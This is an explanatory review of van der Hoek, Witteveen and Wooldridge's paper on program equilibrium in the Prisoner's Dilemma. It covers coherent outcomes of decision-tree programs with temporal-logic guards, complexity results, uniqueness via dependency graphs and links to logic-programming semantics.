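# "Program equilibrium: a program reasoning approach" by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge

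## What problem did the paper set out to solve?

Program equilibrium is a concept in game theory for games that people play through computer programs. Each player hands in a program, every program can read the text of the others, and the programs then choose the players' moves. This can make cooperation stable in games where it would collapse between ordinary players who meet only once. Tennenholtz named and formally defined the idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). His programs used a rival's text only to check whether it matched their own, character by character. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) set out to replace that check with a test of what the rival program does.

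Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, computer scientists at Liverpool and Delft, had a first version ready for LOFT 2010, a conference on logic and the foundations of game and decision theory. They submitted a longer version to the *International Journal of Game Theory* in December 2010. It appeared online in December 2011 and in print in 2013, so citations give different years. The conference version, *Program Equilibrium*, already contains the central framework and the main result on computational difficulty. The journal version is about twice as long. It adds a condition under which a group of programs settles on exactly one outcome, a sketch of how to represent infinite games, and a long comparison with logic programming, in which a program is a set of if-then rules. It also acknowledges J. V. Howard, an important predecessor whom the conference version leaves out.

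### Why defection wins in the ordinary game

The base game, the ordinary game for which the programs play, is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The conference version has these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
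| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation for the row player, and the same is true for the column player. If both follow their own interest, they get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), this argument requires only that each player know his own payoffs. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player gains by changing alone.

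In an infinitely repeated game, the threat of punishing a defection in later rounds can sustain cooperation. Players can't make that threat in a game with only one round. Each would like to make a commitment that depends on the other's, such as "I will cooperate if you will". The difficulty is giving that sentence a precise meaning when both players want to say it.

### A program that recognises its own text

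Programs can supply the meaning. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of an action. Each program receives the texts of all the programs, its own included, and returns an action in the base game, or a probability for each action. The base game then determines the payoffs. A program equilibrium is a choice of programs from which no player gains by switching alone. In symbols, the programs (p₁, …, pₙ) form a program equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative program pᵢ′,

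Uᵢ(p₁, …, pᵢ′, …, pₙ) ≤ Uᵢ(p₁, …, pᵢ, …, pₙ),

where Uᵢ is player i's expected payoff. This is simply a Nash equilibrium of the program game. Payoffs also have to be well defined, so Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, in which every program halts, and assigns a very low payoff to anyone who submits a faulty program.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma he has both players submit this program, called T here:

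> If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

Two copies of T find that the texts match, and both players get 3. Now let player 2 keep T while player 1 tries something else. Whatever the new program is, its text differs from T, so T defects. That leaves player 1 with these possibilities:

- The new program cooperates, and player 1 gets 0.
- It defects, and player 1 gets 1.
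- It cooperates with probability p, and player 1 expects 1 − p.
- It follows the same logic as T in different wording. Then it too finds a mismatch and defects, for a payoff of 1.
- It is faulty, and player 1 takes the penalty.

None of these is close to 3. A more sophisticated program doesn't help either, since even one that simulated T perfectly would only find that T is about to defect. Defection still dominates in the base game, where we hold the opponent's action fixed while a player changes his own. We can't do this in the program game, because the opponent's action depends on the program the player submits.

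T does not rule out mutual defection. Two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium, since no program can get a payoff above 1 against an unconditional defector.

Tennenholtz then worked out how far the trick reaches. A list of payoffs, one per player, is *feasible* if the players can obtain it as expected payoffs when each randomises independently over his own actions. It is *individually rational* if every player gets at least his threat point, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold him when he responds as well as he can:

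vᵢ = min over the others' mixed strategies of (max over i's actions of i's expected payoff).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat point is 1, because an opponent's harshest move is to defect, and the best response is to defect too. His theorem is that the payoffs attainable in program equilibrium are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones. He notes that the "folk theorems" for repeated games put similar conditions on payoffs.

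The proof extends T to any number of players. Everyone submits the same text, which contains a target strategy for each player and, for each possible deviator, the strategies the others can use to hold him to his threat point. If all the texts match, the programs play the target strategies. If one player's text differs from the rest, the other programs punish him, and he gets no more than he could have got by submitting the common text. A mismatch between texts triggers punishment, as a past betrayal does in a repeated game. No program equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma can give a player less than 1, because any player can guarantee that much by submitting a program that always defects.

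The theorem allows some rather unfair outcomes. Suppose the common text makes player 1 always cooperate and player 2 cooperate half the time. Player 1 expects (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 and player 2 expects (3 + 5)/2 = 4. Both exceed 1, so this is also a program equilibrium. The theorem shows which outcomes programs can sustain, but gives no reason to expect the players to get 3 each.

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had already proposed this program, called MIRROR, which cooperates only with copies of itself, for a tournament whose entrants read each other's programs. In his example, five MIRROR programs and five unconditional defectors each play all the others once, with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Each MIRROR program scores 13 points and each defector scores 9.

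Howard also had to show that a program can recognise itself. It can't store a complete copy of its own text, since the stored copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. His solution splits the text into instructions and a quotation of those instructions. The program checks that the first part of the opponent's text matches the quotation, and that the rest is the same quotation again. He wrote this as a working program in BASIC. Just before his paper was printed, he learned that R. P. McAfee had independently reached the same result in an unpublished article of 1984.

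In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) credit all three men and call the program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only within the clique of its own copies. They say its main virtue is that it is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates while its opponent defects.

### One extra space

The main flaw is easy to trigger. As Howard pointed out, anyone can add a few spaces to a line of the program, adjust the stored quotation to match, and get a new program that recognises itself but not the original. If one player submits the original and the other submits the spaced version, both programs defect and each player gets 1 instead of 3.

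This mismatch is not an equilibrium, since either player would gain by copying the other's text. But the players submit at the same time, and if both make the switch, the texts mismatch again. Cooperation through T therefore relies on the players agreeing beforehand on the exact text, which is a lot of coordination to assume between players who meet once. Barasz and colleagues consider giving the program a list of acceptable texts but find this brittle, because somebody has to work out in advance which programs deserve cooperation, and the program itself does none of that reasoning.

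Another, more philosophical complaint is that if both players have the same program, they are effectively one individual, and nobody is really playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Van der Hoek and colleagues quote this objection from Howard and endorse it. They make him sound more troubled by it than he was, because he raised it in order to answer it. He argued that a program could look only at the subroutine its opponent uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperate if that part matched its own. Two such programs might differ in everything else, and would be separate individuals, as twins are. He also observed that two programs can be written so that each recognises the other but neither recognises itself. These are decent answers to the worry about identity, but they don't solve the problem of the extra space, because they still rely on comparing texts, whether of subroutines or of whole programs.

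### From comparing meanings to checking behaviour

An obvious fix is to compare the programs' meanings. Van der Hoek and colleagues treat the meaning of a program text as a function that takes the texts of all the players' programs and returns an action. Adding a space to T doesn't change that function, so spacing would no longer matter if a player submitted a program that cooperates when the opponent's program has the same meaning as its own.

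No program can carry out this comparison in general, which is to say that program equivalence is undecidable. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge state this without proof, but it can be shown briefly. Given any computer program M, we can write a player's program that runs M for as many steps as the opponent's text has characters, then cooperates if M has stopped and defects if it hasn't. This program always finishes. It has the same meaning as "always defect" exactly when M never stops, because if M does stop, the player cooperates with any opponent whose text is long enough. So a method for deciding whether any two programs have the same meaning would also decide whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

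Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, derives the same limit from Rice's theorem, a general result about which properties of programs an algorithm can decide. He then offers a partial solution in which programs cooperate with their "kin", for instance all the programs that can be generated from a common ancestor by mechanically adding redundant instructions. An algorithm can decide this sort of kinship, so adding such instructions no longer prevents cooperation. But some programs outside a family of kin behave exactly like its members. Such a program cooperates with every member of the family, but they all defect against it.

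Full equivalence is also a stricter condition than a player needs. Two programs with the same meaning respond alike to every possible opponent, but a player in a one-shot game cares about a single encounter. And undecidability concerns programs in general, so a method could still handle a restricted class of them.

Van der Hoek and colleagues take both openings by borrowing from model checking, a standard technique for verifying computer systems. An engineer describes a system, typically one with finitely many states, as a graph of states and the possible steps between them. He then writes the property he cares about in temporal logic, which has operators for "next", "eventually" and "always". An algorithm tests whether the graph satisfies the formula. The authors' first sketch of a program along these lines amounts to the following:

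> If the other program, when it faces mine, satisfies the formula "cooperate", then cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The condition "when it faces mine" is needed because a program may cooperate with some opponents and defect against others. In the sketch, the opponent's program therefore receives both texts as inputs before the check takes place. Differences in spacing and wording don't matter unless they affect what the opponent's program does. This is also the authors' reply to the complaint about identical individuals. Their programs require an opponent "producing a certain behaviour, given my behaviour", rather than an identical one as earlier programs did.

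They warn readers not to take the notation of this sketch too seriously, and it does hide a difficulty. If both players submit the program, whether each copy cooperates depends on what the other does. Howard had already found this problem in programs that simulate each other, which run for ever because each waits for the other's result. Barasz and colleagues later studied one way around it, a program called FairBot that cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it.

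Van der Hoek and colleagues expected real programming languages to bring great technical complexity and probably require a lot of computation, so they had the players submit finite decision trees instead. The branches of these trees carry conditions on what the players do. The researchers then looked for coherent outcomes, which are combinations of paths through the trees on which every condition is true.

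## How do the programs condition on each other, and is the result an equilibrium?

In the framework of van der Hoek and colleagues, a program is a finite tree that forks in two at every step. Each node has an action. The root's action is "null", which means doing nothing, and each level below the root represents one round of the base game. Each branch has a guard, a logical condition that must be true for the program to take that branch. The two guards at a fork are negations of each other, so every fork has the form "if Φ, do this, otherwise do that".

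For the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma a single fork is enough:

> If Φ, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The player decides only which condition to put in place of Φ. A condition that is always true makes the program cooperate unconditionally, and one that is always false makes it defect unconditionally. A two-round program has three forks, one for the first round and one for each action the player may have taken in that round. An encounter is a set of players and their trees, which must all have the same number of rounds.

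### What a guard can mention

The guards come from a logic with two layers. The first layer describes a single player's path through his own tree, one position at a time:

| Formula | When it is true at a position on the path |
|---|---|
| do(a) | the node there carries action a |
| previously φ | there is an earlier position, and φ is true at the one just before |
| next φ | there is a later position, and φ is true at the one just after |
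| eventually φ | φ is true there or at some later position |
| once φ | φ is true there or at some earlier position |

"Not", "or", "and" and "if … then" combine these formulas in the usual way. The second layer attributes the formulas to players, so (2 : φ) means that φ is true of player 2's path at the same position. The same connectives join such expressions into longer guards.

A guard applies at the node where its branch begins, just before the next move. Writing C for cooperate and D for defect, (2 : do(C)) therefore means that player 2 cooperated in the round that has just ended, and (2 : next do(C)) means that he cooperates in the round now being played. "Eventually" also covers later moves, which nobody has made yet. A player's guard may mention his own actions, so player 1 can submit a program that cooperates if (1 : next do(D)), meaning if he defects in the same round.

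No ordinary program could act on a future move, or on a simultaneous one that depends on its own. The framework avoids the difficulty by not running the programs at all. We start instead from a complete record of what everybody does from the first round to the last, which amounts to one path through each player's tree. Then we check the record against the guards. It is a coherent outcome if every guard along every path is true. In symbols, an outcome ω of an encounter E is coherent if, for every player i and every step u,

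E, ω, u ⊨ Cᵢ(ωᵢ[u], ωᵢ[u+1]).

Here ωᵢ[u] is the node that player i's path reaches at step u, Cᵢ gives the guard on the branch between two nodes, and ⊨ means that the left-hand side makes the guard true. The definition still works when the conditions are circular, but then more than one record may pass the check, or none may.

### Checking the one-shot game

A single round has only four records to check. A pair of actions is coherent if each player cooperates when his guard is true and defects when it is false.

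Copy-Now has the guard "my opponent cooperates in this round", written (2 : next do(C)) when player 1 submits the program. The program with the reverse guard, "my opponent defects in this round", is called Opposite here. The table shows whose move contradicts his own program in three encounters, each listed with player 1 first.

| Actions | Copy-Now and Copy-Now | Copy-Now and Opposite | Always cooperate and always defect |
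|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | coherent | player 2's | player 2's |
| C, D | both players' | player 1's | coherent |
| D, C | both players' | player 1's | both players' |
| D, D | coherent | player 2's | player 1's |

Two copies of Copy-Now have two coherent outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Copy-Now and Opposite have none, because Copy-Now has to match Opposite's action while Opposite has to differ from Copy-Now's. Two unconditional programs always have exactly one coherent outcome.

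The number of coherent outcomes depends on the programs' guards. A program that cooperates exactly if it defects has no coherent outcome with any opponent. If both players submit "cooperate exactly if I cooperate", all four outcomes are coherent, because either action is consistent with each program. Van der Hoek and colleagues also find a case with three coherent outcomes, in which player 1 cooperates exactly if both players cooperate, and player 2 defects exactly if both defect. These programs exclude only the outcome where player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects.

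The definition also covers any number of players. Suppose five people vote. Three vote yes exactly if a majority votes yes, and the other two vote yes exactly if everyone does. The outcome is coherent if all five vote yes, if all five vote no, or if the first three vote yes and the other two vote no.

### What the guards gain over comparing texts

Coherence depends only on whether guards are true, so rewording a guard without changing when it is true doesn't change the coherent outcomes. In their conference version, van der Hoek and colleagues put two negations in front of player 2's Copy-Now guard, and mutual cooperation remains coherent. *49*, a podcast episode (Filan, 2026), has a more natural example from Caspar Oesterheld, who works on program games. One player writes "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the two programs are different,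 defect, else cooperate". Syntactic comparison fails to match these programs, but in a decision tree the equivalent change only swaps the order of the two branches.

The gain is not limited to programs that differ only in wording. Copy-Now and an unconditional cooperator behave very differently in general, yet mutual cooperation is the only coherent outcome when they play each other. Copy-Now's guard also prevents it from being exploited.

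Van der Hoek and colleagues present a pair of Copy-Now programs as the "straightforward encoding" of Tennenholtz's program, but this encoding loses the guarantee of mutual cooperation. Two copies of Tennenholtz's program can only cooperate, because each chooses its action by checking a text that is already fixed. Each Copy-Now program instead checks the other's action, which depends on its own, so mutual defection is also coherent.

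The paper also considers a stronger condition, which is to cooperate exactly if the statement "if I cooperate, he cooperates" is true. According to the paper, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both still coherent outcomes for two such programs. This appears to be a mistake. In classical logic, which the paper uses, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. A player who defects therefore makes "if I cooperate, he cooperates" true, so his program requires him to cooperate. Defection is never justified, and mutual cooperation is the only coherent outcome. That seems desirable, but the program has no coherent outcome against an unconditional defector, whereas Copy-Now defects.

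### Tit-for-tat and guards about the future

In a game of several rounds, tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then repeats the opponent's previous move. As a guard on every branch that leads to cooperation, this is

start or (opponent : do(C)),

where "start" is true only at the root. If both players submit it, the first round must be mutual cooperation, which forces the same in the second round and so on to the end. That is the only coherent outcome. If one of them begins with a defection instead, the players take turns defecting. (The guard printed for this second program has an "or" where it needs an "and". As printed, it gives a program that cooperates in every round after the first.)

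The paper has two less forgiving programs. Grim-Trigger defects if the opponent has defected in any earlier round:

(opponent : once do(D)).

Unforgiving-Ever defects if the opponent defects at any time, whether in the past, now or in the future:

(opponent : once do(D)) or (opponent : eventually do(D)).

Van der Hoek and colleagues say that when player 1 submits tit-for-tat and player 2 submits Unforgiving-Ever, constant cooperation is the only coherent outcome. Their own definitions allow another. Take a game of two rounds in which player 1 plays C and then D, while player 2 plays D both times:

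- Player 1 cooperates in round 1, as tit-for-tat always does at the start.
- Player 1 defects in round 2, because player 2 defected in round 1.
- Player 2 defects in round 1, because player 1 will defect in round 2.
- Player 2 defects in round 2, because player 1 is defecting in that round.

Every guard is true, so the outcome is coherent. Player 2 punishes a defection that happens only because he punishes it. He gets 6 in total over both rounds under the conference version's payoffs, the same as from constant cooperation, but player 1 gets 1 instead of 6.

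The slip is a little surprising, because on the next page the authors find a second outcome of this kind for Grim-Trigger against Unforgiving-Ever, in which player 1 cooperates once and every other move is a defection. Even there, they say in the sentence just before that constant cooperation is the only outcome for the same pair of programs.

Finite trees also limit these examples to games with a fixed last round. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge sketch a way round this by allowing graphs with loops, so that a player can stay at a cooperating node until some condition becomes true and then move to a defecting one for good. A guard can refer to the whole history, so it can count the opponent's defections without the extra states a conventional finite-state machine needs. A finite graph still can't represent some strategies, such as answering each defection with two, because the player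 might have to remember an unlimited number of punishments not yet carried out.

### From outcomes to payoffs

None of these examples has involved an equilibrium so far. In an equilibrium, no player gains by switching programs, so checking for one requires knowing each player's current payoff and his payoff after each possible switch. In Tennenholtz's model, every combination of programs has an expected payoff for each player, because each valid program determines what its player does. In van der Hoek and colleagues' model, a combination of programs has a set of coherent outcomes, which may be empty or contain several outcomes with different payoffs.

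Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge write that coherence is "not a notion of rationality", since it makes no reference to what the players prefer, and that it is "quite distinct from, and prior to" the solution concepts of game theory. In the conference version they called the same outcomes "stable" and described the idea as a solution concept, so they seem to have become more careful. They argue that having several outcomes or none is no more of a problem for coherence than for Nash equilibrium, since a game can have several Nash equilibria too. The comparison doesn't quite work, because a game with several Nash equilibria still has a definite payoff for every combination of strategies, whereas a program game would not if some combination of programs had several outcomes or none. Barasz and colleagues make a related objection, that the approach does not correspond to an algorithm.

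Even a unique coherent outcome need not be an equilibrium, as one of the paper's examples shows. Player 1 chooses left or right, and player 2 sees the choice before responding. Player 2's program picks his better reply in each case, which gives player 1 a payoff of 4 after left and 3 after right. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge suppose that player 1 knows this and give him a program that always goes right. The only coherent outcome then gives him 3, but he would get 4 by switching to a program that always goes left.

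For two copies of Copy-Now, the answer depends on which rule picks the outcome when several are coherent, and the paper doesn't supply one. The following calculation uses the paper's definitions, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, but it is not one of the paper's results.

Suppose first that the rule picks mutual cooperation whenever it is coherent, and that an encounter with no coherent outcome gives each player at most 3. Both players then get 3. If player 1 switches to any other program, player 2's Copy-Now still matches whatever player 1 does, so only mutual cooperation and mutual defection can be coherent. Player 1 gets 3 from mutual cooperation, 1 from mutual defection, and at most 3 if neither is coherent, so he can't gain by switching. The same is true of player 2, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

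Now suppose the rule picks mutual defection, so both players get 1. If player 1 switches to unconditional cooperation, mutual cooperation becomes the only coherent outcome and he gets 3, so the pair is not an equilibrium. The pair is still not an equilibrium if the rule tosses a coin between the two outcomes, because each player would expect 2 and could again get 3 by cooperating unconditionally. Copy-Now sustains cooperation only if the rule is certain to select it.

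*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) builds such a rule into a closely related model. Each player submits a function from the others' actions to his own. If some combination of actions is consistent with all the functions and no player prefers another consistent combination, the players agree on it and receive its payoffs. Otherwise everybody gets 0. Under this rule, two copies of Copy-Now agree on mutual cooperation and form an equilibrium. Bastianello and Ismail prove that in any two-player game, a combination of actions can be an equilibrium outcome exactly when each player gets at least the payoff he can guarantee himself with a fixed action.

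### What should an incoherent encounter pay?

The stronger guard "if I cooperate, he cooperates" needs no selection rule, since two such programs have only one coherent outcome. If one player switches programs, the result is either mutual cooperation again or no coherent outcome, so the pair is an equilibrium as long as the payoff for incoherence is at most 3. Only that payoff now deters defection. Bastianello and Ismail set it at 0, which has an odd effect in a framework where guards can mention a player's own actions.

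Let player 2 submit this program:

> If both of us defect, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

If player 1 cooperates, the guard is false and player 2 defects, which is coherent. If player 1 defects, player 2 must cooperate if and only if player 2 defects, so neither action is coherent. The program therefore allows only the outcome in which player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects, with payoffs of 0 and 5. If incoherence also gives a payoff of 0, player 1 can't get more than 0 with any program, so he may as well cooperate unconditionally. Player 2 already has the highest payoff in the game, so this is an equilibrium, of a kind that Tennenholtz's theorem rules out.

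Bastianello and Ismail avoid this problem with two players, because their functions can't refer to a player's own action. The problem returns with four or more players. They note that every combination of actions can then be an equilibrium outcome, since the other players' functions can contradict one another whenever somebody deviates.

Tennenholtz's penalty for faulty programs is hard to apply here, because it requires a program to be at fault. When Copy-Now meets Opposite, neither program is at fault, since each would work against an unconditional opponent.

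Another possibility is to leave the payoff undefined, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) does for programs that run for ever. Cooper and colleagues compare a player's program only with alternatives that halt against the other players' programs. Applied to coherence, this would ignore player 1's switch to defection in the example above, and the lopsided outcome would again count as an equilibrium. They face the same danger, and restrict the programs they allow so that nobody can gain by strategically failing to halt.

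For the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple choice is to treat an incoherent encounter as mutual defection and give each player a payoff of 1. A player can then guarantee himself at least 1 by always defecting, so no equilibrium gives either player less. The Copy-Now pair, with a rule that favours cooperation, remains an equilibrium, as does the pair with the stronger guard.

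## When do the programs settle on one outcome, and how hard is it to tell?

A rule for choosing among coherent outcomes, or for assigning payoffs when there are none, is useful only if someone can find the coherent outcomes. In a one-shot game with two actions per player, two players have four records to check and thirty players have more than a billion, so it matters whether a quicker method exists.

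### Checking, deciding and counting

Van der Hoek and colleagues separate three tasks: checking whether a given outcome is coherent, deciding whether an encounter has any coherent outcome, and counting the coherent outcomes.

Checking takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. The method starts with the smallest parts of each guard, marks the positions where they are true, and builds up to the whole guard. For example, "eventually φ" is true at a position if φ is true there or if "eventually φ" is true at the next position, so one pass backwards from the last round determines every position where it is true.

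Deciding whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if a polynomial-time check can confirm every "yes", given the right evidence, which here is a coherent outcome. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) calls the question of whether one exists the biggest open problem in mathematics.

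Counting the coherent outcomes is #P-complete. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem, and the #P-complete problems are the hardest of them. Counting the coherent outcomes is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because anyone who knows the number also knows whether it is zero.

### Turning a formula into an encounter

The proof uses satisfiability, a decision problem listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. Given a formula built from variables with "and", "or" and "not", the problem, which is NP-complete, is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the formula true. Van der Hoek and colleagues turn any such formula into an encounter that has a coherent outcome exactly when the formula can be made true. A fast method for finding coherent outcomes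 would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

The encounter has only one round. Each variable has its own player, who can act or do nothing, and acting means that the variable is true. His program is "act if I act, otherwise do nothing". Either choice is consistent with it, so together these players can produce any assignment. One more player, z, has the same two options and this program:

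> If the formula is false and I act, do nothing. Otherwise, act.

Suppose the formula is false. If z acts, his guard is true and his program requires him to do nothing. If he does nothing, the guard is false and his program requires him to act. If the formula is true, the guard is false whether or not z acts, so he acts, which is consistent with his program.

For the formula "x₁ or x₂", the possibilities are:

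| Player for x₁ | Player for x₂ | Formula | Coherent action for z |
|---|---|---|---|
| acts | acts | true | act |
| acts | does nothing | true | act |
| does nothing | acts | true | act |
| does nothing | does nothing | false | none |

The encounter has three coherent outcomes, one for each way of making the formula true. The same correspondence holds for every formula, so counting coherent outcomes is at least as hard as counting satisfying assignments, a standard #P-complete problem. (In the diagram in their conference version, van der Hoek and colleagues leave out the "not" that makes z test whether the formula is false. The proof beside it uses the correct guard.)

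With one more step, which the paper doesn't take, the construction also shows that it is hard to recognise an encounter with exactly one coherent outcome. Take any formula F, add a new variable y, and build the encounter for this formula:

(y and F) or (not y and all the variables of F are false).

Setting every variable to false always satisfies it, and any other satisfying assignment must make both y and F true. The encounter therefore has exactly one coherent outcome if F is unsatisfiable, and more than one if F is satisfiable. So a fast test for uniqueness would again give a fast test for satisfiability.

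### Many players or many rounds

Every tree in this proof has a single fork, so the difficulty comes from the number of players. If that number is fixed, say at two, deciding and counting both take polynomial time. Each player has one path for each leaf of his tree, so we can check every combination of paths.

But we are measuring time against the size of the trees, which roughly doubles with each round. A tree for r rounds has 2ʳ⁺¹ − 1 nodes. For 20 rounds, that is about two million nodes and one million paths, and two such trees have about 1.1 trillion combinations of paths. So a method can take polynomial time in this sense and still be impractical for a long game. The graphs with loops that van der Hoek and colleagues sketch for infinite games would be much smaller, but the paper's complexity results don't cover them.

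### Which moves depend on which

Uniqueness is hard to recognise in general, but a simple condition on the guards can guarantee it. Van der Hoek and colleagues draw a *dependency graph* with a point (i, t) for each player i and round t. An arrow runs from (j, s) to (i, t) if one of player i's guards for round t mentions player j's move in round s. They prove that the encounter has exactly one coherent outcome if the graph has no cycle, meaning that no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point.

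As stated, the theorem is not quite right, because a player's move also depends on where he is in his own tree. Suppose a player cooperates in round 1 exactly if he cooperates in round 2, and in round 2 he repeats his first move. His tree can express the repetition without mentioning any move, by making the guard for cooperating in round 2 always true at the fork he reaches by cooperating and always false at the fork he reaches by defecting. If his opponent plays unconditionally, the paper's definition gives a single arrow, from the player's second move to his first, and no cycle. Yet he can coherently cooperate twice or defect twice. If in round 2 he instead does the opposite of his first move, there is no coherent outcome.

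The repair is to add an arrow from each of a player's moves to his next one, which turns both of these examples into cycles. The paper's proof then works:

1. A finite graph without cycles has a point with no incoming arrows. This must be a first move whose guards mention no other move, so we can already tell which guard is true, and the player's action is fixed.
2. Next, take a point whose incoming arrows all start from moves that are already fixed. We know which fork the player has reached and whether each guard there is true. The two guards are negations of each other, so exactly one branch is open.
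3. Repeat until every move is fixed.

The result is coherent because every move followed a true guard. It is the only coherent outcome because there was never a choice.

When two tit-for-tat programs meet, every arrow runs from an earlier round to a later one, so there can't be a cycle. When two Copy-Now programs meet, each player's move depends on the other's move in the same round. This is a cycle, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Tit-for-tat against Unforgiving-Ever also produces a cycle, since player 2's first move depends on later moves by player 1 that respond to it. This cycle is how the second outcome in that encounter can arise.

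The paper's corollary is that an encounter has exactly one coherent outcome if the players only choose unconditionally or respond to the past. The theorem covers slightly more cases. Copy-Now against an unconditional cooperator has no cycle, because only one player conditions on the other. Even a guard about the future creates no cycle if the future move doesn't depend on the player who conditions on it.

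But the theorem doesn't cover two players who each want to say "I will cooperate if he will", which is the commitment the paper was meant to make precise. Where the theorem does apply, we can work out the moves one after another, which answers the objection that coherence corresponds to no algorithm. The new framework is also least needed in those encounters, because ordinary programs could handle them by remembering past moves or simulating an opponent who doesn't simulate them back.

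Programs can have a single coherent outcome even when their dependency graph contains a cycle. Two programs with the guard "if I cooperate, he cooperates" depend on each other, but their only coherent outcome is mutual cooperation. The encounter for the formula "x₁ and x₂" also has just one coherent outcome, although each player's move depends on itself. The graph shows only which moves a guard mentions, not how the guard uses them, so the absence of cycles is sufficient but not necessary for a single outcome.

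### The same programs as if-then rules

Van der Hoek and colleagues also translated encounters into logic programs to see whether coherence agrees with established ways of interpreting mutually dependent rules. Each fork becomes two rules, one for when its guard is true and one for when it is false. The rules include the time and the player's position in his tree, and a guard with "eventually" becomes a chain of "or"s over the remaining rounds.

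For one round, we can leave out the times and positions. Let C₁ mean that player 1 cooperates and D₁ that he defects, and similarly for player 2. Two Copy-Now programs become:

- C₁ if C₂
- D₁ if not C₂
- C₂ if C₁
- D₂ if not C₁

A *model* is a set of statements that satisfies every rule when we take the statements in the set as true and all others as false. Not every model describes an outcome, since the set in which both players cooperate and defect at once is also a model. In a *supported model*, each statement must also be the conclusion of some rule whose condition is true. Being a model means that a player takes every action whose guard is true, and support means that he takes no others. Coherence requires exactly this, and van der Hoek and colleagues prove that the coherent outcomes of an encounter correspond exactly to the supported models of its logic program.

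The pair above has two supported models, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In a game of r rounds, two Copy-Now programs can settle on either one in each round independently, which gives 2ʳ supported models, or 1,024 for ten rounds.

The correspondence also offers a practical way to search for coherent outcomes. Lifschitz's *Thirteen Definitions of a Stable Model* explains that a model is supported exactly when it satisfies the program's "completion", a logical formula that turns each "if" into "if and only if". Satisfiability solvers can search for such models directly. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and these solvers are often much faster than checking every combination.

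Logic programmers usually ask for more than support. They want a model to be *minimal*, meaning that no smaller part of it is also a model, so that it contains nothing unnecessary. Supported models can fail this test. With the two rules "a if b" and "b if a", the set containing a and b is supported, but the empty set is a model too. (The paper's example has only the rule "b if a", which doesn't work, because nothing then supports a.)

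Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that this never happens with logic programs that come from encounters. Suppose we could remove some statements from a supported model and still have a model, and consider the earliest move we removed. The player is still at the same fork, and one of its two guards must be true, so the smaller model must contain one of his two actions there. We removed the action he took, so it must contain the other one. But then the original model contained both actions, which no outcome does. Minimality therefore can't decide between cooperation and defection for the Copy-Now pair, since defection is a separate action rather than the absence of cooperation.

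Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge finally compare coherent outcomes with *answer sets*, which they describe as the dominant interpretation of logic programs. They define an answer set as a smallest assignment that satisfies the rules, where each statement can be true, false or unknown. The Copy-Now pair has a single answer set, in which every move is unknown. Neither of player 1's rules applies, because nothing establishes whether player 2 cooperates. To get definite moves, they add a rule requiring each player to take exactly one action in each round. They then prove that the answer sets correspond exactly to the coherent outcomes.

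### Cooperation that supports only itself

The standard definition, from Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, gives a different result for the original rules. They read "not C₂" as "C₂ is not derivable", whereas the paper's definition reads it as "C₂ is false". To test whether a set of statements is a *stable model*:

1. Delete every rule with a condition "not B" where B is in the set.
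2. Delete the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules.
3. Work out what follows from the rules that are left. The set is stable if exactly its own statements follow.

The following calculation, which is not in the paper, applies this test to the four rules of the Copy-Now pair:

| Set | Rules left | What follows | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁, C₂ | C₁ if C₂; C₂ if C₁ | nothing | no |
| D₁, D₂ | C₁ if C₂; C₂ if C₁; D₁; D₂ | D₁, D₂ | yes |
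| C₁, D₂ | C₁ if C₂; C₂ if C₁; D₁ | D₁ | no |
| D₁, C₂ | C₁ if C₂; C₂ if C₁; D₂ | D₂ | no |

Only mutual defection remains, because each player's cooperation is supported only by the other's. Lifschitz describes an equivalent definition in which each statement must have support from statements that come earlier in some ordering, and C₁ and C₂ can't each come before the other. If a logic program has no circular support of this kind, its supported and stable models are the same. With the added arrows, an encounter whose dependency graph has no cycle always gives such a program, so the two interpretations can disagree only when the graph has a cycle, a case the uniqueness theorem doesn't cover.

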